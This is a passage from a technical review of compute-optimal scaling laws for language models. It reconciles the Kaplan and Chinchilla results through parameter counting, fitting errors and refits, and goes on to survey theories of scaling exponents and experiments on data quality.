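Porian and colleagues also checked the batch-size correction that had lowered the 2020 exponent from 0.88 to 0.73. They kept their tuned settings but restored the long warmup and the incomplete count of compute, and got an exponent of 0.717. So the correction Kaplan and colleagues calculated worked about as well as actual tuning would have, and the remaining error came from the other two problems. Those problems were hard to detect from the losses because, at small budgets, the 2020 set-up made the loss too high and the measured compute too low. These two errors nearly cancelled,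 so the curve of loss against compute almost coincides with the fully corrected one, even though the advice on model size is very different.

The size of each step depends on the order in which the team made the changes, so the table doesn't show a fixed share of the disagreement for each change. The team also tuned on runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured that ratio, although a further analysis suggested that the effect was small. The experiments used about 3 × 10²¹ operations in total, only half a percent of Chinchilla's training compute, but the final fit, extrapolated more than 20,000-fold, predicts a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

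All three problems fade as models grow. The last layer becomes a small part of the total, a fixed warmup becomes a small part of the run, and performance depends less on exact settings. The 2020 exponent described small models trained in a particular way reasonably well, but it failed when developers extended it to large ones.

### Simulating the 2020 study from Chinchilla's formula

Pearce and Song asked what Kaplan and colleagues would have measured if Chinchilla's formula were exactly right. To answer, they needed to convert between the two ways of counting parameters. If a model's width and depth grow together, the parameters in its layers grow as the cube of the width, while the embedding table grows only in proportion to the width. The embedding table therefore grows as the cube root of the rest. Fitting this relation to the models in the Chinchilla study gave

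N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N leaves out the embeddings. The two parts are equal at about 10 million parameters each. Below that the embeddings dominate, and far above it they hardly matter.

Pearce and Song put this relation into Chinchilla's loss formula and looked for the best N at each compute budget, excluding embeddings from compute as well. The best N is no longer a power law in compute. Its local exponent is still β/(α+β) for very large models, but for very small ones it is β/(α/3+β), which equals 3/4 when α and β are equal. Between these extremes, the exponent briefly rises above both values.

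They then simulated training curves for 20 models with between 790 and 1.58 billion non-embedding parameters, about the range Kaplan and colleagues had used, and fitted a single power law to the best ones. The exponent was 0.74 with the constants from the original Chinchilla paper and 0.78 with the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, compared with the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had reported. Most of the contradiction can therefore arise even if the models trained in the same way.

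Pearce and Song found the same in a small experiment with five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Analysing the same runs both ways, they got an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without embeddings. Changing the learning-rate schedule had much less effect. With all parameters counted and the best learning rate for each model, the exponent was 0.49 with no decay, 0.46 with one decay schedule per model, and 0.49 with six training lengths per model and matched decay. Moving from the 2020 schedule to Chinchilla's therefore raised the exponent slightly, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had expected it to fall. Tuning the learning rate also mattered, since using one rate for all five models raised the exponent to 0.58.

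The same approach also explains why the two studies disagree about how fast loss falls with compute. Chinchilla's formula implies an exponent of 0.155 to 0.178 for the part of the loss above the irreducible level, while the 2020 study found 0.057 for the whole loss before correcting for batch size. Analysing the simulated curves as the 2020 study did, without embeddings or an irreducible term, gave 0.066 to 0.069.

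The two 2024 accounts agree on the largest cause but describe it differently. Porian and colleagues blame leaving out the last layer's compute, while Pearce and Song blame leaving out the embedding parameters. When a model's last layer and embedding table share one matrix, these are the same weights. Both teams also found that learning-rate decay matters little and that the learning rate needs tuning.

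The two studies differ on how much counting leaves unexplained. Pearce and Song tried to reproduce the published exponent of 0.73, and counting alone nearly accounted for it. Porian and colleagues started from the uncorrected 0.88 and needed warmup and tuning as well. Their controlled training runs are better evidence on warmup and tuning, because Pearce and Song's simulation relies on Chinchilla's formula, which cannot represent a badly chosen warmup or batch size. The simulation also applies that formula to models more than 50,000 times smaller than the smallest one in the Chinchilla study. Pearce and Song regard the two explanations as complementary, and counting does look like the largest factor for small models.

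A more recent study shows how much the exponent can depend on which parameters are counted. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, Saunders, Ren and He (2026) trained models that pass on information as on-off pulses, similar to nerve cells. The vocabulary matrices made up between 15% and 67% of the models' parameters. The same 19 runs gave an exponent of 0.75 with no vocabulary matrices counted, 0.62 with the output matrix included, and 0.56 with both. All three fits matched the data about equally well, so fit quality could not show which count was right.

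### The error in Chinchilla's third fit

Chinchilla's own estimates also disagreed. The envelope and IsoFLOP methods of Hoffmann and colleagues pointed to about 20 tokens per parameter, while their parametric fit pointed to far more. They had not released their data, so Besiroglu and colleagues rebuilt much of it from a chart. They read each run's size and compute from the position of its dot in the graphics file, and its loss from the dot's colour. The colour scale had 256 shades, which limits the accuracy of the losses to about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and excluded five with unusually high losses and fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter.

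Their fit to these runs was clearly better than the published one. It was

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

which implies an exponent of 0.513 for model size, with a standard error of 0.018. The published fit had an exponent of about 0.454 and an 80% interval from 0.454 to 0.455. An interval that narrow would have required roughly 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

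A member of the original team confirmed the cause. The fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and with the optimizer's settings this made it stop before reaching the best fit. It also stopped early each time it refitted the formula to a resampled set of runs to estimate the uncertainty, so the constants barely moved from their starting values and looked very precise.

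Rounding added to the disagreement. The paper gives the data exponent as 0.28, but its source files give 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, the rounded value makes the data term 13% too large.

The effect on the recommended model is easiest to see at Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations, where C/6 is 9.6 × 10²². The best size is G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). With the printed constants, the exponent is 0.28/0.62 = 0.4516 and G is 1.345, so

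N = 1.345 × (9.6 × 10²²)^0.4516 ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁰

With the refitted constants, the exponent is 0.3658/0.7136 = 0.5126 and G is 0.1196, so

N = 0.1196 × (9.6 × 10²²)^0.5126 ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁰

Dividing 9.6 × 10²² by N gives the number of tokens.

| Constants | A | α | B | β | Best N | Best D | Tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As printed | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
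| Unrounded | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Refit | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

Rounding the exponents alone changes the optimal model size from 40 to 32 billion parameters. The refit is less sensitive: rounding its exponents to 0.35 and 0.37 changes the result from 72 to 78 billion. Small changes in an exponent have a large effect because the formula raises numbers in the billions and trillions to that power. Anyone using these formulas to plan a training run needs the exponents to at least four decimal places.

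After the refit, the third method agrees with the other two and with the model that DeepMind trained. This strengthens the case for equal scaling, because the Chinchilla study's strongest evidence for much smaller models came from a computing error.

The individual constants are still poorly determined. Restoring the five excluded runs raises the estimate of B from about 2,000 to 12,530, with a standard error of more than 60,000, but the recommended ratio only moves to about 26 tokens per parameter. The ratio also becomes less certain at compute budgets further from the data. At 10²⁶ operations, Besiroglu and colleagues found that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with their fit.

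### Later checks on the data and the fitting methods

The Chinchilla study also had a problem with its parameter counts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the sizes of the 50 models listed in the Chinchilla paper from their widths, depths and other dimensions. Every one differed from the listed size, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. When they repeated the fit with the recalculated sizes, the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter and varied slightly less across compute budgets.

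They then deliberately distorted the model sizes to see what would break the result. Multiplying every size by the same factor changed the best ratio but not its trend. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters did change the trend, because a fixed number is a much larger share of a small model than of a large one. The fitted α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 as they shifted the sizes by up to about 40 million parameters either way. Subtracting parameters made the best ratio fall as compute grew, which is the pattern in the 2020 advice. Leaving out an embedding table distorts the sizes in roughly this way, so the test independently supports the counting explanation. It doesn't show that the formula is right, or that the result would hold if the models were trained differently.

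Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, examined the IsoFLOP method, which many laboratories use because it is simple. The method fits a symmetric parabola at each compute budget, but a real IsoFLOP curve is symmetric only if α and β are equal. Otherwise, the parabola's lowest point is slightly off the best model size. With Chinchilla's published exponents and model sizes from a sixteenth to 16 times the best one, the error is 4%, even with perfect data. This error is the same at every budget, so the method estimates the exponent correctly and gets only the level wrong.

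A more serious error arises when the sampled model sizes are not centred on the best one. If the centre drifts as budgets grow, the exponent is wrong too. The published curves for Chinchilla, for Meta's Llama 3 and for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek all show signs of this. Even in simulations without bias, the parabola method's estimates of the exponent had about eight times the variance of those from a direct fit of the whole formula. The direct fit is therefore the better method if the fitting program runs properly, even though it went wrong in the Chinchilla paper.

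Czech and colleagues make a proper fit easier by using the fact that once α and β are fixed, the other three constants follow from ordinary linear regression. The program therefore searches over two numbers instead of five. This removes much of the numerical difficulty, but the result still depends on which runs go into the fit. Using only the Chinchilla runs below 10²¹ operations, they got an exponent of 0.56 to 0.57, whereas Besiroglu and colleagues found 0.51 with the larger runs included.

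Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how far the standard fitting procedure falls short of the best possible fit. On four published sets of runs, its fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. More starting points did not always help, and on the Llama 3 data a coarse grid gave a better fit than a finer one. Their alternative rules out regions of possible constants until it can guarantee that the fit is close to the best one. It also reports the full range of predictions from fits that are nearly as good.

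Readers often cannot check such choices. Li and colleagues found analysis code for only 19 of 42 papers, and many of the papers left out details needed to repeat the fit. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), another survey, warns that the optimizer, the measure of error and the starting values can each change the fitted law considerably.

A better fit does not help if the formula has the wrong shape. Chinchilla's formula adds a size term and a data term, so the benefit of more data is the same for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on 404 published runs with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. They found that increasing size and data together lowers the loss by more than the two separate improvements would suggest. They therefore raise the sum of the two terms to a power k:

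L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1 this is Chinchilla's formula. Allowing k to vary cut the average error on larger models from 1.5% to 0.5%, and on longer training from 2.0% to 0.9%. For runs well beyond the fitted range in both size and data, the error fell from 5.2% to 0.7% on the team's own 134 runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the published ones.

The rule for the best split has the same algebraic form as before, but its fitted constants are different, so the best split changes too. According to Videau and colleagues, the gap between the two formulas' optimal ratios grows with budget, reaching about 100-fold at the budgets of the largest current models. This challenges the 20-to-1 rule more seriously than any of the fitting errors, because both formulas describe small runs quite well. Measured optima were closer to the new formula's predictions.

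*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) supports equal scaling. It fixes both loss exponents at 1/3, so the best model size grows as the square root of compute (an exponent of 0.5), and the two coefficients determine the ratio of data to model size. The paper reports that this agrees with the Chinchilla runs and with the 2025 collection of runs that Videau and colleagues also used. Support for an exponent near 0.5 is therefore decent over the range tested so far, but there is much less support for any particular ratio at compute budgets thousands of times larger.

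### How much a wrong ratio costs

The disagreement lasted partly because the loss changes so little around the best size, where the effects of more parameters and fewer tokens cancel. Suppose a developer makes the model k times the best size and trains it on 1/k times as many tokens. Under Chinchilla's formula, the part of the loss above E is then multiplied by

(β·k^(−α) + α·k^β) / (α + β)

which for small misses is about 1 + (αβ/2)(ln k)².

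The same penalty can be expressed as compute. With the best split, the loss above E falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). Making up for the mistake therefore takes about

exp[(α + β)(ln k)²/2]

times as much compute. With the refitted exponents, α + β is 0.71, and a model twice or half the best size needs about 19% more compute to reach the same loss. That is close to Kaplan and colleagues' estimate of 20% for a similar range. The two studies thus agree on how flat the curve is around its minimum, even though they put the minimum in very different places.

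Czech and colleagues measure this as wasted compute, the part of a budget a developer could have saved by reaching the same loss with the best split. The full formula with the refitted constants gives the following results for Gopher's budget.

| Model size | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Extra loss | Compute wasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 billion (printed constants) | 3.0 trillion | 93 | 0.007 | 20% |
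| 40 billion (unrounded constants) | 2.4 trillion | 59 | 0.003 | 11% |
| 72 billion (refit) | 1.3 trillion | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| 144 billion | 660 billion | 4.6 | 0.005 | 16% |
| 280 billion (Gopher's size) | 340 billion | 1.2 | 0.019 | 47% |
| 485 billion (2020 formula) | 200 billion | 0.4 | 0.038 | 70% |

Following the faulty third fit would have wasted 11% to 20% of a developer's compute budget, and following the 2020 formula would have wasted 70%. But most of the differences in loss are smaller than the random variation between runs. A few runs near the optimum therefore cannot show exactly where it is, so researchers fit curves to wide sweeps of runs, and their choice of curve strongly affects the estimated optimum.

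The loss curve around the best model size also gets flatter as budgets grow. In the experiments by Saunders and colleagues, the fitted parabolas imply that missing the best size by a factor of two raises the loss by 0.16 at 3 × 10¹⁷ operations and by 0.05 at 10¹⁹. The share of compute wasted does not shrink in the same way, since in Chinchilla's formula it depends only on k and the two exponents. Getting the ratio right is therefore equally important at any scale for a developer who cares about the budget, but less important at larger scales for one who cares only about the final loss. Czech and colleagues note that at very large budgets the irreducible loss would dominate and the split would stop mattering.

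Czech and colleagues reanalysed the runs that Meta had used to plan the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The parabola method recommended about 60% more tokens than a direct fit to the same runs. If the direct fit is right, following the parabola method would waste 6.5% of the budget, or about $1.4 million (90% interval: $0.4 million to $2.9 million). Nobody trained a second model at that scale to check this estimate. Most of the difference came from a few badly placed or nearly flat curves, and the two methods agreed once the team filtered those out.

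A model half the best size wastes about as much training compute as one twice the best size, but the smaller model needs only a quarter as much compute to generate each token.

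## Theories of where the exponents come from

A fitted curve describes the training runs behind it but gives no reason to expect the trend to continue. A theory could give one, and could also predict an exponent from something researchers can measure without training large models. Splitting a compute budget doesn't require knowing the exact values of the exponents for model size and training data, α and β, if they are known to be equal, because the additive loss formula then implies that model size and data should grow at the same rate.

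Several different mechanisms produce power laws, so a straight line on logarithmic axes doesn't show which one is responsible. Better tests measure the proposed cause separately or check another of the theory's predictions.

### Cutting up the data manifold

Data that take thousands of numbers to record often vary in far fewer independent ways. Mathematicians call the surface on which such data lie a manifold, and its intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of independent directions along it. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed that a network uses its parameters to divide this surface into small regions and fit a simple function in each.

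If the regions have width s, it takes about s^(−d) of them to cover the surface. The number of regions grows with N, so s shrinks as N^(−1/d). Many networks in effect fit a linear function in each region, and a linear function misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s². Squaring that error gives s⁴, and cross-entropy above its irreducible level behaves the same way. Therefore

L(N) − E ∝ N^(−4/d)

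and α is about 4/d. This would also explain why the trend lasts so long. Halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many parameters, so when d is large, even a modest gain in resolution spans many orders of magnitude in model size.

Sharma and Kaplan tested this by training "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated d separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' internal activations, and found that it was close to 4/α. When they replaced the squared error with the error raised to a power p, the exponent changed to 2p/d, as predicted.

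The match for language was much worse. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 implies a d of about 53, but measurements inside a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model gave at least 90. Sharma and Kaplan considered this consistent with the theory because 4/d is only a lower limit on α, which can be higher if the data have a simple structure. But the theory concerns loss above a floor, so Chinchilla's α of about 0.35 is a fairer comparison, and it implies a d of only 11. The method for measuring d is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions.

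*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to data. The distance from a new point to the nearest of D training examples shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the same reasoning gives the same exponent for data as for parameters. The paper found a closer link in linear models, where swapping the roles of training examples and model features turns one loss formula into the other. The two exponents matched in experiments on handwritten digits with linear models built on random features.

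Equal exponents imply a constant tokens-per-parameter ratio, but Bahri and colleagues derived each exponent for models trained to their optimum with the other resource effectively unlimited. A compute-optimal run is limited by both parameters and data, and it stops before the model reaches its optimum. When one resource is far more plentiful than the other, adding more of it follows a different law, in which the remaining benefit shrinks as 1/D or 1/width regardless of the dataset. Bahri and colleagues called the link between the data exponent and d "less clear" on standard image datasets.

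### Learning skills in order of frequency

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues assumed that knowledge comes in discrete pieces, such as a fact or a procedure for addition, which a model either has or lacks, and that models learn the most frequently needed pieces first. Suppose the k-th piece is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α). A model with the first n pieces still fails wherever a later one is needed, and the frequencies of the later ones add up to roughly n^(−α). If every piece takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, and the loss above its floor falls as N^(−α).

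For data, they assumed that a model needs a fixed number of examples of each piece. The n-th piece turns up about D·n^−(1+α) times in D tokens, so the number of pieces learned grows as D^(1/(1+α)), and

β = α/(1 + α)

Learning twice as many pieces takes twice the parameters but more than twice the text, because the later pieces are rarer, so the data exponent is smaller than the parameter exponent. With α = 0.35, the best model size would grow as C^0.43, and a thousandfold increase in compute would nearly triple the tokens-per-parameter ratio.

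The mechanism works in an artificial task that Michaud and colleagues built from 500 subtasks of unequal frequency. In each subtask, a small network had to compute whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. Networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed a smooth power law. In Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same text, the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes rather than in a single drop. The theory fits this result only if most predictions depend on several pieces of knowledge.

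Its rule for data fits large training sweeps badly. In the Chinchilla runs, Besiroglu and colleagues found a parameter exponent α of 0.348 and a data exponent β of 0.366, but the rule predicts a β of about 0.26 from that α. *Neural Scaling Universality* reports exponents of 0.30 for size and 0.35 for data in Farseer, the collection of 404 published runs that Videau and colleagues used. The rule would give 0.23 for data. In both cases the data exponent is larger than the parameter exponent, while the rule predicts that it should be smaller.

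A more direct theory derives the exponent from the statistics of text. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a model can use a token n places back only if its training text is large enough to distinguish a real correlation from chance. Chance correlations shrink as 1/√D, where D is the number of training tokens, and real ones weaken with distance as n^(−b), so the usable context grows as D^(1/(2b)). With n tokens of context, uncertainty about the next token exceeds its floor by an amount proportional to n^(−g), so the loss above the floor falls as D^(−g/(2b)). The predicted exponents matched the learning curves of small models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. This is a strong test because Cagnetta and colleagues did not fit the formula to those curves, although they did estimate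 g from the losses of trained models.

The theory covers only runs limited by data, so it doesn't give an optimal split of compute. It also predicts exponents of 0.14 to 0.19, lower than the 0.28 to 0.37 in fits to the Chinchilla runs. *Neural Scaling Universality* suggests that the lower values describe an earlier stage of training. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) also derives power-law scaling from regularities of language, starting with how word frequencies fall with rank, but it leaves the values of the exponents to future work.

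### Overlapping representations

A language model of width m represents each token as a list of m numbers, which is a direction in m-dimensional space. At most m directions can all be perpendicular, but a model a few thousand numbers wide has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, so their directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argued that the resulting interference determines the scaling law. With many more directions than dimensions, even the best arrangement leaves squared overlaps of about 1/m. The loss depends on these squared overlaps, so the part of the loss caused by this interference falls as 1/m.

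They tested this in a small network that compresses a list of features and then reconstructs it. When the network stored only the most frequent features, the loss depended on how the frequencies were distributed, much as in the theory of discrete skills. When it stored all the features with overlaps, the exponent for width stayed near 1 across very different frequency distributions, except highly skewed ones. The loss can therefore follow a power law even when the data does not. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) also suggests this, reporting power laws in models trained on random walks through graphs.

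Liu and colleagues found that squared overlaps in the output layer did shrink roughly as 1/m in four families of open language models, and that the exponent for width was 0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for the Chinchilla models. This is better evidence than a loss curve alone because they also measured the overlaps. But they did not study scaling with data, so they make no prediction about the tokens-per-parameter ratio.

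*Neural Scaling Universality*, by two of the same authors, fills the gap with two more mechanisms. Each layer makes a similar small correction, and averaging the errors of ℓ layers gives a loss term that falls as 1/ℓ. The softmax step, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, slows learning as predictions sharpen, giving a term that falls as D^(−1/3). N is proportional to m²ℓ, and the best shape keeps width m proportional to depth ℓ. N then grows as m³, so the width and depth terms both fall as N^(−1/3). This matches the exponent for data, so the best ratio of data to parameters stays constant.

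The theory assumes that the three errors add and that the number of tokens is a good proxy for the amount of optimization. When the paper fitted the exponents to the Chinchilla runs, it got 0.34 ± 0.01 for data, 0.87 ± 0.06 for width and 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth. The data exponent agrees well with the theory's prediction, the width exponent is two standard deviations below it, and the depth exponent is too uncertain to provide much of a test.

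### An information-theoretic case for equal growth

Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*, derived how to split compute between model size and data. They modeled data generated by an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, and a learner whose network has finite width. The learner makes one error because its network is too small to match the source, and this error falls as 1/N. It makes another because it has too few examples to find the best settings for its network. This second error is at most the information the learner must acquire divided by the number of examples, D.

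The best allocation depends on how fast that information grows with the size of the network. If it grew in proportion to N, the best allocation would be N ∝ C^(1/3) and D ∝ C^(2/3), as older bounds by the statistician Andrew Barron imply. In Jeon and Van Roy's set-up, only a limited number of the source's hidden units carry much weight, however wide the learner is, so the information grows only logarithmically. The two errors then fall roughly as 1/N and 1/D, and the optimal amounts of parameters and data both grow as √C, apart from logarithmic factors.

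An earlier version, *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2022), works out those factors, which make the tokens-per-parameter ratio rise slowly with compute. The analysis also implies that more complex data, such as longer stretches of text, should shift the budget toward larger models. In experiments on synthetic data with up to about 150,000 examples, the optimal model size did not grow in proportion to the data at small budgets, but at the largest budgets the results were consistent with proportional growth.

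Those experiments used the same kind of artificial data as the theory, and nobody has shown that text has the property that keeps the information small. The proof also assumes a learner that reasons perfectly from its data, and it minimises an upper bound on the error instead of the error itself. Its exponents are both about 1, so the loss above the floor should fall roughly as C^(−1/2), whereas the refitted Chinchilla formula gives about C^(−0.18). The argument shows how equal growth in model size and data can arise, but it doesn't describe language models closely enough to confirm that they follow this rule.

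### A solvable model with several optima

Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, studied a linear model simple enough to solve mathematically. Its inputs have many components, and the j-th has typical size j^(−a). The correct answer is a weighted sum of the components, with weights j^(−b). The model has N adjustable parameters, each of which multiplies a random mixture of the components, and it trains on each example once.

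Chinchilla's formula has one term for limited size and one for limited training. The solution adds a term that depends on both, which comes from the random mixing, and another for the noise in training on individual examples. The optimum lies where the two largest terms cross, and which two these are depends on a and b:

| a | b | Exponent for N | Tokens per parameter as compute grows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
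| Above 1/2 | Below 1/2 | 1/(2a + 1) | Rises |
| Above 1/2 | Between 1/2 and a | b/(a + b) | Rises |
| Above 1/2 | Above a | 1/2 | Constant |
| 0.29 to 1/2 | Above 1/2 | 1/2 | Constant |
| Below 1/2 | Below 1/2, with a + b above 1/2 | 1/2 | Constant |
| Below 0.29 | Above 1/2 | Above 1/2 | Falls |

Equal growth of model size and data is optimal across a large part of the range, which Paquette and colleagues took as a hint of a universal law. In some of these cases, though, equal growth results from training noise, so a different optimizer could change the optimum. To apply the table to language, researchers would need values of a and b for text and a reason to treat a transformer as a linear model with fixed features.

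The simulations also test the methods behind Chinchilla. In a case where the true exponent is 0.5, the envelope and IsoFLOP methods gave 0.508 and 0.525. In other cases, the measured exponents were still changing at the largest sizes reachable in a day on one GPU. A small sweep can therefore give a slightly wrong exponent even when an exact law exists.

### The constant near 20

These theories predict how the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with compute, but none of them gives the ratio of 20, because its level depends on constants that researchers have to fit. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, a ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A when both exponents are near 0.35. Doubling B/A would multiply the ratio by about seven. The constants depend on the text, the tokenizer, the architecture and the optimizer, so a universal ratio is unlikely.

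Even with both exponents fixed at 1/3, *Neural Scaling Universality* gets best ratios of 36 from the Chinchilla runs, 21 from Farseer and 60 ± 38 from Pythia. The best ratio also depends on the formula. The 36 comes from a fit with separate terms for width and depth, while the paper's fit to the same 235 Chinchilla runs with a single term for model size implies about 24.

Researchers disagree about whether the ratio is constant. Videau and colleagues located the optimum in the Farseer runs by smoothing the measured losses, without assuming a scaling formula, and found that the ratio fell as C^(−0.14) or C^(−0.15). At that rate, a hundredfold increase in compute would roughly halve the ratio. *Neural Scaling Universality* found a much weaker decline in the same runs, about C^(−0.04), but only after dropping the 80 runs with the highest losses and fitting curves whose shape assumes exponents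 of 1/3. If the steeper decline is real, it contradicts the theories that predict a constant ratio and, even more strongly, the theory of discrete skills, which predicts a rising ratio.

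## Experiments on data quality and composition

The constants in Chinchilla's formula were fitted to particular training text and can differ for other text. Whether the best split also changes depends on which constants change. E does not appear in the condition for the optimum, αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so data that only lowers E lowers the whole loss curve without changing the best model size.

| Change in the formula | Best model size | Best tokens per parameter |
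| --- | --- | --- |
| E falls | Same | Same |
| A and B fall by the same factor | Same | Same |
| B falls | Larger, by one factor at every budget | Lower, by one factor at every budget |
| A falls | Smaller, by one factor at every budget | Higher, by one factor at every budget |
| β rises | Grows faster with compute | Shifts toward falling with compute |
| α rises | Grows more slowly with compute | Shifts toward rising with compute |

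People who say good data beats plentiful data usually mean that one good token is worth several poor ones. If each token is worth q ordinary ones, D in the formula becomes qD, which divides B by q^β. The best model size then grows by a factor of q^(β/(α+β)), and the best ratio of tokens to parameters shrinks by the square of that factor. With the refitted Chinchilla exponents, doubling the worth of every token makes the best model 43% larger and cuts the best ratio at Gopher's budget from 18 to 9. A change in an exponent can matter far more, because its effect keeps growing with compute.

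### The same fit on different datasets

The best-known claim that data quality changes the exponent comes from DeepSeek's 2024 report on DeepSeek LLM. DeepSeek repeated the IsoFLOP analysis on several datasets. According to Porian and colleagues, the exponent for model size was close to Chinchilla's on the main dataset but reached 0.578 on OpenWebText2, which DeepSeek attributed to the higher quality of that text. *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws* (Pandey, 2024) quotes DeepSeek's reasoning that good data has "logical clarity and less predictive difficulty after sufficient training". With an exponent of 0.578, the best tokens-per-parameter ratio halves with every hundredfold increase in compute. Chinchilla's formula would give this exponent if α stayed at 0.348 and β rose from 0.366 to 0.476.

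Other checks found smaller differences. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent was only 0.03 higher for GitHub code than for C4, and they concluded that the dataset hardly matters as long as training stays within one epoch. Porian and colleagues trained on OpenWebText2, as DeepSeek had, but got an exponent of 0.518 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.54) instead of DeepSeek's 0.578. Text quality can't explain why two teams got different exponents from the same dataset, so the 0.578 may have little to do with quality. Porian's team suspected repetition, since OpenWebText2 has only about 30 billion tokens and DeepSeek's larger runs probably went through it more than once. Repeated text improves a model less than new text does, so at large budgets extra compute helps more when it goes into a bigger model, and the exponent rises. The fitting method could also have skewed the result, because Czech and colleagues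 found signs of badly centred model sizes in DeepSeek's published curves.

Pandey varied the data more directly by generating token sequences from six artificial grammars of increasing complexity. He measured complexity as the ratio of compressed to original size under the compression program gzip, which ran from 0.11 for the simplest grammar to 0.61 for the most complex. For each grammar he trained models of 4.2 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100,000 to 100 million tokens. His fits imply that the best model size grows as C^0.55 on the most compressible data and C^0.20 on the least compressible, so text that is harder to compress favours more training data over a larger model. Real code compresses better than ordinary prose, so the slightly higher exponent on GitHub code is consistent with this.

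The size of this effect is doubtful. Four of the five reported fits have a negative E, one of them −1,693, although cross-entropy cannot be negative. Even with the most data, the largest model was trained on only 0.07 tokens per parameter. Two controls do support the general idea. The constants still shifted when Pandey held the vocabulary size fixed, and they did not shift significantly when he changed the grammar but kept compressibility about the same. But compressibility is a poor measure of quality, because a page of repeated advertising compresses very well.

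### Quality as a term in the formula

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, gave quality its own variable, Q, which runs from just above 0 to 1 for clean data:

L(N, D, Q) = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β·Q^γ)

They tested it by deliberately damaging clean text. For the language-modelling runs, they took between 100 million and 10 billion tokens of C4, chose up to half of the samples, and replaced half of the tokens in each with random ones. Lowering Q, the share of samples left intact, from 1 to 0.5 raised the loss from 3.58 to 3.67 with 10 billion tokens and from 4.40 to 4.70 with 100 million.

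The fit gave γ = 0.40 and β = 0.40. Since D^β·Q^γ equals (D·Q^(γ/β))^β, the effective number of tokens is D·Q^(γ/β), and γ/β is about 1 here. A dataset with half its samples damaged was therefore worth about as much as a clean dataset half its size, as if the damaged samples had taught the model nothing. Subramanyam and colleagues took a γ below 1 to mean that models tolerate damage well, with the effective amount of data shrinking more slowly than Q, but under their formula this happens only when γ is below β. In a second experiment, on English-to-German translation, γ/β was about 0.7, so the damaged samples kept some value.

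If this formula is right, data quality affects loss through B, and poorer data favors a smaller model trained on more tokens. With the refitted Chinchilla exponents, halving quality would roughly double the best ratio of tokens to parameters. The experiments did not test this prediction, because they used one model size per task and so could not measure A or α. Random tokens are also an unusual kind of bad data, since most poor web pages are fluent English with little content.

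A larger experiment with real web text suggests that data selection may barely change the best ratio of tokens to parameters. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked web documents by their similarity to the training questions of standard benchmarks and kept the top-ranked ones. The experiments covered more than 500 models and compute budgets of 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations. Training on the selected text matched the benchmark accuracy of DCLM-Baseline, a strong filtered dataset, with 2.1 times less compute, and matched that of unfiltered text with 4.7 times less. Yet the best ratio was about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter for every selection method. If selection had simply made each token worth 4.7 ordinary ones, the best ratio should have fallen to about a fifth of its unfiltered level.

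The comparison is imperfect because the compute savings are measured by benchmark accuracy. Text that resembles a test can raise the score on that test without making language in general easier to learn. Still, this is the best evidence here that a large improvement in data can leave the compute split unchanged.

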